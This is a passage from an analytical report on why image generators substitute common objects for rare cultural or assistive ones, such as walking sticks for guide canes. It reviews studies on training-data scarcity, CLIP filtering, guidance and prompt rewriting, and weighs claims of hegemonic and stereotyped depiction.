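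Some disagreements came from ambiguous wording. For example, the rubric requires the cane to have white "sections". The second annotator took this to mean at least two, but the rubric's author had meant that one was enough. Other disagreements were matters of judgement, such as whether a pattern was too decorative.

The annotators agreed perfectly on snake boats, but every picture failed, so they could have agreed on the result while disagreeing about the reasons. With the sarees, they agreed on 94% of the final labels but on only 58% of the judgements about heavy embellishment. The table of look-alikes depends on single criteria like this one, so its smaller differences may not be reliable. The difference between 14% for board games and 70% for drums is probably large enough to be real.

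### Evidence from more objects and countries

Six objects are too few to show how widespread the problem is. Larger tests cover many more objects, but they mostly rely on people rating how similar a picture is to the real thing, and these ratings don't distinguish a replacement from a poor drawing of the right object.

For a 2024 study, researchers tested DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 752 named objects and customs from 30 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and festivals. They collected 50 authentic pictures of each and generated 50 more with each model. Trained annotators compared samples of the generated pictures with the authentic ones and rated their similarity from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "so-so". The average rating was below 3 for 56.5% of the objects with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 52.7% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 43.8% with DALL-E 2.

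For some of the lowest-rated objects, the models drew something else entirely. They drew a Western suit for "Tang suit", a Chinese garment, and drops of water for "drop", a Dutch liquorice sweet. In both cases, the ordinary English meaning of a word replaced the named object. About half of the objects were rated below 3, but the models did not necessarily replace all of these, because a clumsy picture of the right object can also be rated that low.

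*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer countries but more objects per country. Its benchmark, CultDiff, lists 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 foods for each of ten countries, or 1,500 objects. Each prompt named the object and its country, as in "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic". Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Flux.1 Dev generated the images, and three people from each country rated them from 1 to 5. The raters compared each image with three real photographs and also rated how well it matched its description.

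Raters gave Flux.1 Dev's images for the United States and the United Kingdom the highest scores for matching the description in clothing, food and architecture. On a scale where 1 meant "not at all" and 2 meant "slightly", the lowest averages were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture. So the raters found that many of these images hardly showed what the prompt had named.

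Bayramli and colleagues conclude that generators draw the objects of well-represented countries better, but they report no statistically significant difference between well-represented and under-represented countries, which they attribute to the small sample. Some of the rankings also don't fit that conclusion. The paper classes China and South Korea as well represented, yet South Korea came last for food with Flux.1 Dev, and China came last in all three categories for overall similarity with Stable Diffusion XL.

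The ratings are also noisy. Agreement among the three raters from each country ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is partly because the survey gave each rater a picture from a randomly chosen model, so raters who seemed to disagree about a dish may have been looking at different pictures of it. The random assignment also meant that each picture received only about one rating on average.

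The most useful evidence about substitution is a short list of recurring errors in the appendix:

- For Korean traditional dress, the models sometimes drew Chinese hanfu or Japanese kimono.
- For Pakistani food, they frequently drew Indian dishes such as dosa or idli.
- For Azerbaijani clothing, they often drew garments like those of the Uzbeks or Kyrgyz.
- For Ethiopian architecture, they frequently borrowed elements from other parts of Africa.

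In these examples, the replacement comes from a neighbouring culture, while the default depictions of kitchens and houses leaned toward the United States. Naming the country and the object seems to get a generator to roughly the right region, but not reliably to the right object. The examples show that such substitutions recur, but the paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how often. The replacement may not always be the more common object. Kimono are better known worldwide than Korean dress, but it is hard to say whether Kyrgyz or Azerbaijani clothing is better known.

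### Current generators

All of these results are for generators that newer ones have since surpassed. No comparable test of whether GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 or later models draw named objects correctly was found, though one may exist. Two studies from 2026 address related questions but don't answer this one.

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested six generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, on photographs, storyboards and comics. Their 140 prompts concern stereotypes about people, such as which of two characters is incompetent, but one observation concerns an object. When a Korean prompt described someone in a designer dress, some pictures showed a wedding dress. Park and colleagues don't say which generators made this mistake, though they found such cultural errors especially frequent in the two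 older open models, Flux.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion XL.

*Polytropos* (2026) tests a more recent OpenAI image service on museum artefacts. AI models describe each artefact in words, the service draws a picture from the description, and another AI model guesses which culture the pictured object comes from. A wrong guess could come from an error in the description, the picture or the guessing model, and the best candidate for that model was right only about 58% of the time. A correct guess doesn't show that the picture matches the artefact, since the wrong Greek vase would still look Greek.

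IMPLICIT-Bench hardly tests objects, so GPT Image 2's high matching score there is little evidence of whether it can draw snake boats. GPT Image-1's results give some reason to expect its successors to do better on rare objects, but they also suggest that progress will be uneven, since the model drew nine good guide canes out of ten and no acceptable snake boats.

Repeating Johnson and colleagues' test would take little work, since they print their rubrics in full and it needs only sixty pictures per generator. It would be best to give each generator the bare name first and then an accurate description, to show separately what it draws from the name alone and how much the description helps.

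## Why common objects displace rare ones

A generator might draw a walking stick for "guide cane" because it trained on few pictures of guide canes, because it links the name too weakly to the object, because its sampling procedure favours typical pictures, or because a language model rewrote the prompt. More than one of these causes can apply. The evidence is strongest for scarce training data and a weak link between name and object. Much of that evidence comes from tests of CLIP, because it is easier to measure whether CLIP recognizes an object than to find out why a generator failed to draw it.

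### How often captions mention assistive objects

A generator gets little practice with objects that captions seldom name. Massiceti and colleagues counted these mentions in three large training datasets. They listed synonyms for the objects in the ORBIT videos, such as "symbol cane" for a guide cane, and searched the captions for them. In LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion captions, they found 70,939 mentions of assistive objects under 222 synonyms and 1,550,043 mentions of other objects under 312 synonyms. The average number of mentions per synonym is therefore:

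- other objects: 1,550,043 / 312 ≈ 4,968
- assistive objects: 70,939 / 222 ≈ 320

The ratio is about 15.5 to 1 (the paper gives 15.6), and it is slightly higher in the other two datasets.

This ratio depends heavily on the choice of synonyms. Massiceti and colleagues used two synonyms for each group of similar everyday objects but 15 for each group of assistive objects, and obscure synonyms lower the average. The totals imply about 156 everyday groups and 15 assistive ones. Dividing by groups instead gives roughly 9,900 mentions per everyday group and 4,700 per assistive group, or only about 2 to 1. That probably understates the difference, because 15 synonyms match more of an object's mentions than two do. Much of the assistive total may also come from things like dog collars, which are much more common than guide canes.

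Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested whether models perform better on concepts that appear more often in training data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both an image and its caption in five training datasets, then compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept improved performance by about the same amount.

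The pattern held for CLIP when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and when they used models trained only on synthetic pictures. This makes it less likely that frequency is just a proxy for another factor. The evidence for generators is weaker because the main result uses an automatic score for how attractive the pictures are. The researchers also report similar trends for how well the pictures match their prompts.

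### Why more data has not closed the gap

Massiceti and colleagues also tested how well 25 versions of CLIP recognize the ORBIT objects. For each picture, CLIP had to pick the right name out of 20. When the object was shown alone, CLIP was right for 41.8% of pictures of assistive objects and 58.9% of pictures of other objects. In cluttered scenes, it was right for 25.8% and 50.9%. Versions trained on more data were more accurate, but the gap stayed roughly constant.

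The logarithmic pattern would explain this. Suppose that accuracy on an object with n training examples is a + b log₁₀ n, and that an everyday object has r times as many examples as an assistive one. The gap between them is then

(a + b log₁₀ rn) − (a + b log₁₀ n) = b log₁₀ r

The number of examples, n, cancels out. If each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and r is 15.5, the gap is about 12 points. A dataset ten times as large, with the same proportions, raises both accuracies by 10 points and leaves the gap at 12. Once accuracy on the everyday object nears 100%, the rarer one can catch up.

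The proportions of concepts seem to stay similar as datasets grow. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts were strongly correlated across four datasets of very different sizes. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but less than four times as many distinct ones, which means much of the extra data repeats what the smaller dataset already contains.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. The Google DeepMind team trained CLIP-like models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computation each time. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made little difference on standard benchmarks but improved results on tests of cultural diversity. When guessing where a photograph of a household item was taken, the largest model's error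 rate fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

However, its error rate for naming the items in the same collection fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%, so a model can get better at identifying where a kitchen is without getting much better at identifying the objects in it. Naming is the more relevant result because a generator that substitutes one object for another has failed to connect a name with the right object.

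Changing the proportions was more effective. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven rare languages from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data to 1% each. The model got much better at matching pictures with captions in those languages and only slightly worse in others. The same experiment with objects would directly test the data explanation. If researchers made guide canes as common in the training data as walking sticks and the generator still drew walking sticks instead, scarcity could not be the main cause.

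Scarcity may also matter less for larger models. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on 290 of the rarest concepts than on a standard benchmark, but the gap seemed to shrink for the largest models. Massiceti and colleagues did not see the gap shrink for assistive objects. GPT Image-1 drew nine good guide canes out of ten, so a generator can learn the object. But the model's training data isn't public, and OpenAI may simply have had more pictures of guide canes.

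### What a CLIP filter removes

Filtering can make a rare object even rarer in the training data. If CLIP recognizes guide canes poorly, a CLIP filter may discard correctly captioned photographs of them.

Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English image-text pairs selected by CLIP with 5 billion chosen at random. The CLIP-filtered data gave better results on Western-oriented benchmarks but worse ones on cultural diversity. A filter they trained on their own unfiltered web data also reduced diversity, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CLIP filtering on CommonPool, a public collection of web pictures, found that the filter was more likely to exclude data about non-Western regions. The filter also removed some already underrepresented groups of people at higher rates than overrepresented groups.

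Neither study counted rare objects. Someone could count the correctly captioned guide canes and walking sticks in CommonPool before and after filtering. If the filter kept the same share of each, it would not be contributing to the substitution.

### A weak link between name and object

If the term "guide cane" is rare in a text encoder's training data, the encoder may give it nearly the same vector as "cane", which would lead the image model to draw the more common object. We found no direct measurement of this for guide canes, so it remains a hypothesis. An investigator could test it by comparing the vectors for "guide cane", "white cane" and "walking stick", then moving the "guide cane" vector away from the "walking stick" vector and checking whether the picture changes.

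The closest evidence concerns cultural style. Shi and colleagues searched the text encoders of two multilingual generators for features that respond strongly to prompts with a cultural description, such as "an Italian architecture", but weakly to the noun alone. For pictures from one generator, PEA-Diffusion, AI models guessed the region correctly 35.6% of the time. That fell to 7.7% when the researchers switched these features off, but only to 33.0% when they switched off the same number of random features.

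They then amplified the features for prompts that contained only a noun. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.9%, nearly as high as when the prompt named the culture. So the generator could already draw the regional styles to some extent, but the noun alone didn't activate the features strongly enough.

This does not show that the noun should have activated those features, because amplifying the features for Italy gives the model much the same information as typing "Italian". The test measures whether a metal box looks as if it comes from the right region, not whether it is a box. A generator might be able to draw Italian buildings but not guide canes.

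*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP models correctly identify 60–80% of pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, but less than 10% in some categories, such as the night snake. One remedy it proposes is to replace an object's name with the synonym that appears most often in the training captions. This can help only if the model has already learned what the object looks like under another name.

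Johnson and colleagues included the synonym "white cane" in their longer prompts for a guide cane. Most of the pictures from the Stable Diffusion models and Flux.1 Dev still failed, so an unfamiliar name is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Guidance

Sampling might also favour typical pictures. At each denoising step, many diffusion models estimate the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

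guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. At w = 1, the system uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Higher values usually make pictures match the prompt more closely but also make them less varied.

In an idealized model, guidance changes the probability of a picture x to something proportional to

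P(x) × P(prompt | x)ʷ

where P(x) is how likely the model is to draw x without a prompt, and P(prompt | x) is how strongly x suggests the prompt. Suppose that at w = 1 the prompt "guide cane" gives 60% walking sticks and 40% guide canes, and that without a prompt the model draws both equally often. At w = 3, the ratio becomes 0.6³ to 0.4³, so 77% of the pictures show walking sticks.

But suppose that without a prompt the model draws walking sticks ten times as often as guide canes. A guide cane is then a much stronger sign that the prompt was "guide cane", and at w = 3 about 97% of the pictures show guide canes. Guidance therefore favours whatever the model associates most distinctively with the prompt, which isn't always the common object. It would amplify a mistaken association but not create one.

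This account of how guidance affects substitution is a hypothesis, since real generators only approximate the formula. To test it, someone could prompt a model for guide canes at several values of w and count the images that show walking sticks instead. Guidance seems a more natural explanation for the lack of variety in defaults, but that also needs testing.

### What prompt rewriting adds

Urman and colleagues studied how commercial systems rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and made 31 more versions of each by naming a place and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. They sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the rewritten prompts.

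The effect of naming a place on the rewritten prompt was measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the versions with and without the place. The average score was 0.21–0.31 for the United States, depending on the system, and up to 0.47 for Finland with prompts in Finnish. A high score isn't necessarily bad, because a prompt about Finland should differ from one that names no country.

A second score measures whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words. It averages the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three systems. In the Swiss and Nordic versions, 77–96% of prompts contained at least one of the ten words, such as "alpine" or "snow", whatever the topic.

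To test whether the rewriting changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev. They used English prompts that named the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India, and had an AI model describe the pictures. With the rewritten prompts, the second score, now calculated from these descriptions, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2 Dev. Kangaroos became characteristic of Australia, and pubs of the United Kingdom, only with rewritten prompts. Each generator was the same in both conditions, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

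India was a partial exception. The generators drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The experiment covers only four countries and the rewriter of one system, GPT-Image-1.5, apart from a smaller follow-up on Switzerland.

These prompts don't name rare objects, so the study shows that rewriting adds stereotyped details, but not that it replaces one object with another. Rewriting also can't be the only cause of substitution, because Stable Diffusion 3 has no built-in rewriter and still failed to draw a snake boat from the name alone.

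Still, a rewriter could cause a substitution if it describes the object incorrectly. Johnson and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list the most important visual features of their six objects. According to its list, a braille notetaker must "resemble an electronic notebook" and have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. If a rewriter added those features to a prompt, even an image model that followed the prompt exactly would draw the wrong device.

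### Repairs by description and example

Trying different fixes also helps show why a model replaces an object. If the model has learned to represent the object but not to link it to its name, a description or a few example pictures should help without retraining. If it has never learned to represent the object, it needs new training data.

Massiceti and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's accuracy with descriptions and with examples. For the first approach, GPT-4 described each object and CLIP compared the picture with the description. For the second, they averaged the CLIP vectors of five example pictures of each object and matched new pictures to the nearest average. The table shows the accuracy of each approach, including only the better of two description methods.

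| What CLIP compares the picture with | Assistive, alone | Other, alone | Gap | Assistive, in clutter | Other, in clutter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4 description | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

Descriptions improved accuracy on assistive objects but slightly reduced it on the others, and that reduction accounts for a small part of the narrower gap. Five examples almost closed the gap for objects shown alone.

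The method that uses examples doesn't involve CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP's image vectors must already distinguish most of these objects from everyday ones, even though CLIP often fails to match the rarer objects with their names. More training data helped here too. With five examples, the gap was 9–10 times as large for versions of CLIP trained on fewer than 100 million pairs as for those trained on over a billion. With large datasets, CLIP thus seems to learn what rare objects look like better than it learns their names.

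However, the test was easier than telling a guide cane from a walking stick. The 19 wrong answers were always everyday objects from different groups, such as keys, so a rough idea of a cane would often be enough to choose correctly. The example and test pictures may also have shown the same individual cane. In cluttered scenes, a gap of 14–15 percentage points remained even with 40 examples.

Recognizing an object is easier than drawing it, and a more descriptive prompt can't make up for an appearance the generator hasn't learned. Udandarao and colleagues had language models write descriptive prompts for rare concepts, then gave the prompts to three image generators. The generators still drew many of the concepts incorrectly, including the ocarina, a small wind instrument, and the chuck-will's-widow, a North American bird.

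### Fine-tuning on one culture's pictures

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data. If models replace less common objects because their training data has too few pictures of them, fine-tuning on more of those pictures should make the replacement less frequent.

In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 300,000 image-caption pairs from a Chinese web dataset, after translating the captions into English. Their benchmark, C3, has 500 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to provoke mistakes about Chinese culture, such as a prompt for a scene with a tea ceremony. People rated the pictures on several criteria, with higher scores being better.

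| Training data | Required objects present | Culturally appropriate | Visually appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| 300,000 random Chinese pairs | 4.27 | 4.22 | 3.65 |
| 300,000 pairs selected by CLIP | 4.66 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| 300,000 pairs selected by the authors' method | 4.74 | 4.71 | 3.92 |

Even randomly chosen Chinese pictures made a large difference, as the data explanation predicts. But the model's pictures also became more attractive, so some of the improvement may come from extra training in general. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on 300,000 random Western pictures would have shown how much, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

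CLIP filtering helped here, whereas it reduced cultural diversity in the study by Wang and colleagues. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues filtered an entirely Chinese dataset, so CLIP could remove bad captions without replacing Chinese pictures with Western ones. In a mixed dataset, CLIP selects from all the pictures together, so it can keep Western ones in place of others.

In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Kandinsky 3.1 to depict Russian culture. They listed about 8,000 things, from samovars to cartoon characters, and collected about 200,000 pictures. Training on the raw web data gave poor results, so people filtered the pictures and wrote the captions by hand. An AI captioner had often failed to recognize the subject. For example, it described a character from the cartoon *Orange Cow* simply as a pig. The team measured 4.5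 minutes per caption, so writing 200,000 captions by hand would take about 15,000 hours.

Twelve people compared pictures from 120 prompts about Russian culture. They preferred the fine-tuned Kandinsky 3.1 to Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL and the older Kandinsky 2.2, and rated it about level with DALL-E 3. This is weaker evidence than C3 about the effect of fine-tuning, because the competitors were different models. The paper compares Kandinsky 3.1 before and after fine-tuning only through example pictures.

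Translating the captions into English often turned "cosmonaut" into "astronaut", and Vasilev and colleagues blame this for cosmonauts appearing with American flags. Adding new pictures can't teach a generator the difference between two things if the captions use the same word for both. A photograph of a guide cane captioned "walking stick" would cause the same problem.

The model also did poorly on things that have few good pictures, such as characters from old films, even though the team repeated the whole dataset 50 times during training. Repetition adds no new views of the object. The shortage of pictures should be easier to fix for guide canes, which people can still photograph, and Massiceti and colleagues suggest collecting pictures from the websites of companies that make assistive devices.

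## Whether a common depiction is also a hegemonic or stereotyped one

A generator may draw a walking stick for "guide cane" because guide canes are scarce in its training data. Critics of such pictures usually mean more than this when they call the walking stick common, hegemonic or stereotyped, and they often use those words interchangeably. But each word is a different claim that needs its own evidence.

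### Three properties

For an image generator, a common object is one that appears often in its training data, though it may be rare in real life. For example, advertisers rely heavily on wheelchairs to show disability, but fewer than one in ten disabled people use one, according to research by the Business Disability Forum that RetailWire reported.

Calling a depiction hegemonic is a claim about power. In his prison notebooks, written between 1929 and 1935, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used "hegemony" for the leadership that a social group gains through other people's consent rather than by force. Schools, churches, families and newspapers spread the group's outlook until most people take it for common sense. By extension, an object's form is hegemonic if people treat it as the normal one because a dominant group uses it. Counting pictures can't establish this, because evaluators also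 have to identify the dominant group and show that people take its version as the norm.

A stereotyped depiction reduces a group to a narrow, fixed image, which need not be typical of the group. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, use a definition from social science in which stereotypes come from the features that most distinguish a group from other people. One way to express this is as a ratio:

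distinctiveness = P(feature | member of the group) / P(feature | anyone else)

Suppose that 8% of disabled people and 0.1% of other people use a wheelchair, and that 60% of both groups wear glasses (invented figures). Disabled people are then 80 times as likely as others to use a wheelchair, but equally likely to wear glasses. The wheelchair becomes the image of disability, although far more disabled people wear glasses.

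Generators show this pattern strongly. Lichtenberg and colleagues made 119,680 pictures with 17 generators, from prompts such as "photo of a disabled person reading a book", and sorted them into ten clusters. In two clusters, "wheelchair" was among the most common words in the AI-written captions. Judging by the cluster sizes, these two held about 73% of the pictures for prompts with the word "disabled".

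An accurately drawn object can also become a stereotype through repetition. If every picture of a blind person included a guide cane, the pictures together would wrongly suggest that all blind people use one.

A depiction can be common, hegemonic or stereotyped without being either of the other two. Pencils are common, but they don't belong to a dominant group or stand for any group. A formal place setting with three forks is hegemonic because etiquette books present an upper-class custom as the correct way to lay a table, but few meals or pictures of meals look like that. A blindfold on a blind person is a stereotype that Lichtenberg and colleagues often found, but few people, blind or sighted, wear blindfolds.

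### Walking sticks and candy canes

The table applies the three definitions to errors that people have found in generated pictures.

| Error | Common? | Hegemonic? | Stereotyped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking stick for a guide cane | Probably | Yes, relative to blind people | No |
| Candy-cane stripes on a guide cane | Probably | No | No |
| Indian features for a Bangladeshi subject | Probably | Yes, within South Asia | Not necessarily |
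| False patterns on a South Indian drum | Unclear | No | Probably |

One theme in Johnson and colleagues' guide cane rubric is that the cane should not be confused with "more hegemonic objects", such as those that mostly sighted people use. That test is too weak on its own. Most people are sighted, so sighted people are the main users of almost everything, including umbrellas. Many people who use walking sticks are also old or disabled, so they are a dominant group only with respect to sight.

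Language gives better evidence that the walking stick is the norm. English speakers can call a walking stick a "cane", but they usually add "white" or "guide" for a blind person's cane, as if it were a special case. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because people tend to give the shorter name to whatever they mention more often. The walking stick isn't a stereotype of blind people, since it replaces the cane that shows a person is blind.

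The same theme in the rubric also rules out candy-cane stripes, although no dominant group walks with a striped cane. The stripes probably come from the word "cane", which generators have also learned from pictures of sweets. In Johnson and colleagues' test, canes failed for stripes but never for being wooden walking sticks, so every failure under the "hegemonic" theme involved an object that isn't hegemonic. (The rubric puts curved handles, which do come from walking sticks, under a separate theme about whether a blind person could use the cane.)

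### India as the default for South Asia

A group can be dominant in one comparison and marginal in another. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) studied this in *AI's Regimes of Representation* with 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academic researchers and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country.

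In the first meeting, participants discussed good and bad depictions of their cultures. They then suggested subjects and prompts. The researchers developed these into 120 prompts and sent each one to two of four generators. In the second meeting, each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

Some images showed the Western default that earlier studies measured. For example, the prompt "a photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. But participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh also described India as a default, and said the clothes in images for "South Asian family" looked Indian.

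That prompt named no country, but others did. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day honours the Bengali language. Pictures for the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans, who one participant thought looked more like Indian soldiers than Bangladeshi ones. These are substitutions in this report's terms, though Qadri and colleagues call both kinds of error "cultural defaults".

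Participants also found defaults within India, saying the pictures favoured upper-caste and North Indian subjects. An academic from the Dalit community, which is at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, noticed that the pictures for "Indian cultural dancers" showed upper-caste dances such as Bharatanatyam but no folk dances of more marginalized castes. Bharatanatyam comes from Tamil Nadu in the south, so this example is better evidence of a caste default than of a northern one.

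India's size could explain some of this. It has about six times as many people as Pakistan and eight times as many as Bangladesh, so a generator that depicted randomly chosen South Asian families would mostly show Indian ones. Indian participants commented on the "Indian-ness" of the pictures less than other participants did. This is some separate evidence that India serves as a norm, because people often overlook a norm that matches their own lives. However, Indian participants also had less reason to look for Indian-ness.

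The study shows that such errors occur and why people object to them. Qadri and colleagues selected the prompts and pictures and didn't measure how often the errors occur. The generators are also now several years old.

### Making an object more exotic

Substituting a common object makes a culture look more like a dominant one, but a generator can also make a culture look more foreign than it is. Participants told Qadri and colleagues that pictures of South Asia relied on "gaudy" colours, dusty streets and traditional clothes. One said that a picture of Peshawar, a Pakistani city with old frescoes and carved woodwork, showed only a dusty street and a few rickshaws.

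GPT Image-1 adds false patterns to the mridangam, a South Indian drum, which seems to be an error of this kind. The weaker generators make the opposite error and draw a generic drum. A plain drum is neither rare nor hard to draw, so GPT Image-1 may add the patterns because it learned to associate India with ornament.

The false patterns could also come from a general tendency to decorate wooden instruments. One test would be to prompt the same generator for cellos and snare drums and count the false patterns on those. If they were just as common there, they would have little to do with India.

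The distinction matters when fixing a generator, because pushing it to make pictures look "more Indian" might produce fewer generic drums but more false patterns, much as prompt rewriting added the Taj Mahal to pictures of India.

### From error to harm

When a user asks for a guide cane and gets a walking stick, the picture is useless to them. Critics argue that substitution also causes representational harm, which is harm to a group from depictions that stereotype, demean or omit it, whether or not its members asked for the picture. They reason that substitution hides some groups' objects much more than others', and that pictures influence how people see those groups.

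There is good evidence, at least for blind people, that substitution hides a group. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) contrasts blind people with people with dwarfism, whose disability is visible in any picture. Viewers often recognize a blind person only by an object such as a guide cane. If the generator draws a walking stick instead, the person appears sighted. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops found such pictures disappointing, partly because the pictures did not show that blind people have objects of their own.

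The people affected often can't fix the problem themselves. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) had 21 people with various disabilities and health conditions write and edit their own prompts. Rewording mostly failed to improve how the generators depicted them.

Not everyone wants a generator to draw their culture's objects well. An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' study worried that easy copies of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, would make its artists even more obscure. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it would be better to opt out altogether. Substitution doesn't give these participants what they want, because presenting a generic print as kalamkari misinforms people about the art instead of leaving it to its makers, as a refusal would.

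There is also good evidence that failures affect disabled people unevenly. DALL-E 2 drew assistive objects correctly far less often than everyday ones. In a study by Thieme and colleagues, two disability experts reviewed pictures from 662 prompts about ten main types of disability and found more defects for dwarfism, blindness and low vision than for the other types.

The evidence is weaker for nationality. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study thought the generators drew Delhi's Red Fort more accurately than Bangladesh's national mosque, but Bayramli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between well-represented countries and others.

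### Whether the pictures change how people see a group

The claim about influence has the least direct support. Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people for *They only care to show us the wheelchair*. Participants were concerned to see generators repeatedly reduce a disability to a narrow type that matched wider social stereotypes. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary of the focus groups, the people in the pictures often looked sad, lonely or inactive. Participants also called pictures dehumanizing when they gave a device more prominence than the person using it. Even an accurately drawn wheelchair can therefore contribute to harm if it dominates the portrait.

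These focus groups show that disabled people object to the pictures, which is a reason to change them, but not that the pictures change what other people think. Some of Qadri and colleagues' participants described that kind of effect from older media. An Indian woman said that people abroad often asked her whether India was full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. If a film can do this, generated pictures plausibly can too, though a popular film with a story may affect people more than a picture on a leaflet.

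*Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to direct evidence. One participant had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked DALL-E 3 for a blind woman pouring milk this way. Five pictures failed to show it, even after she described the technique in detail, and she then said, "maybe it's not a thing." The failures had made her doubt a true belief. This is only one person, and the case concerns a technique rather than an object, but someone who had only heard of guide canes could come to doubt them in the same way.

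The same study asked 103 US adults how likely they would be to use various pictures in a presentation about disability. Before any guidance, pictures with stereotypes scored an average of 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for pictures without them. A one-page explanation of common stereotypes lowered the scores for stereotyped pictures by about 0.6 points. People seem fairly willing to share such pictures, which could expose a wider public to a generator's errors. The study didn't measure how this would affect the public's beliefs.

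### The objection from rarity

A sceptic can accept that all these errors occur but deny that social dominance has anything to do with them. Generators also struggle with rare things that aren't associated with any marginalized group, such as the ocarina and the chuck-will's-widow. If generators fail on rare things whether or not they are associated with a marginalized group, social dominance isn't needed to explain the failures.

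Rarity and resemblance to a common object could well be the immediate cause of these replacements. A good test would compare objects that are equally rare in captions and equally similar to a common object, but are associated with different groups. One such object is the shooting stick, a walking stick with a fold-out seat that wealthy British people traditionally take to field sports. If generators replaced shooting sticks with ordinary walking sticks as often as they replace guide canes with them, rarity and resemblance would be enough to explain both.

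However, even a rule that treats all rare objects alike affects minority groups most, because these groups are small and the objects that only they use tend to be rare. A sighted birdwatcher might be unable to get a good picture of a chuck-will's-widow but can still get pictures of nearly everything else in daily life. A blind person might be unable to get pictures of a cane, a braille notetaker and a liquid level indicator, all of which they may use every day.

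Rarity may also have social causes. Thieme and colleagues point out that older media often left disabled people out, and that filters then discard some of the pictures that exist. A count of captions measures only the end result, so it can't show whether power played a part. Guide canes would be less common than walking sticks even if photographers treated everyone equally.

### Missing evidence about viewers

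Another objection is that critics infer how depictions of objects affect the public from studies of how people are portrayed. A picture of a lonely person in a wheelchair evokes pity, but a picture of a cane with the wrong handle may not affect a viewer's attitude to blind people.

The reply depends on which harm the critic means. Testimony from blind people who find the picture disappointing is good evidence that it affects them directly. Claims about public attitudes need an experiment. Researchers could show one group of sighted people accurate images of guide canes and another group generated substitutes, then ask both to pick out a guide cane from photographs and explain what its user can and can't see. If the groups gave similar answers, the case for a wider harm would be much weaker. Without good evidence of this kind, it is reasonable to treat the effect of object substitutions on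 public attitudes as plausible but unproven.

A single picture with the wrong cane hardly matters, but a generator can repeat the mistake for every user who asks. The repetition matters most for objects that viewers seldom see elsewhere, because those viewers have few accurate pictures to compare with the generated ones.

### Whether "hegemonic" adds anything

If "hegemonic" only means "common, and used by people with power", it doesn't help predict what a generator will draw. A generator learns from pictures and captions, so power can affect its output only through them.

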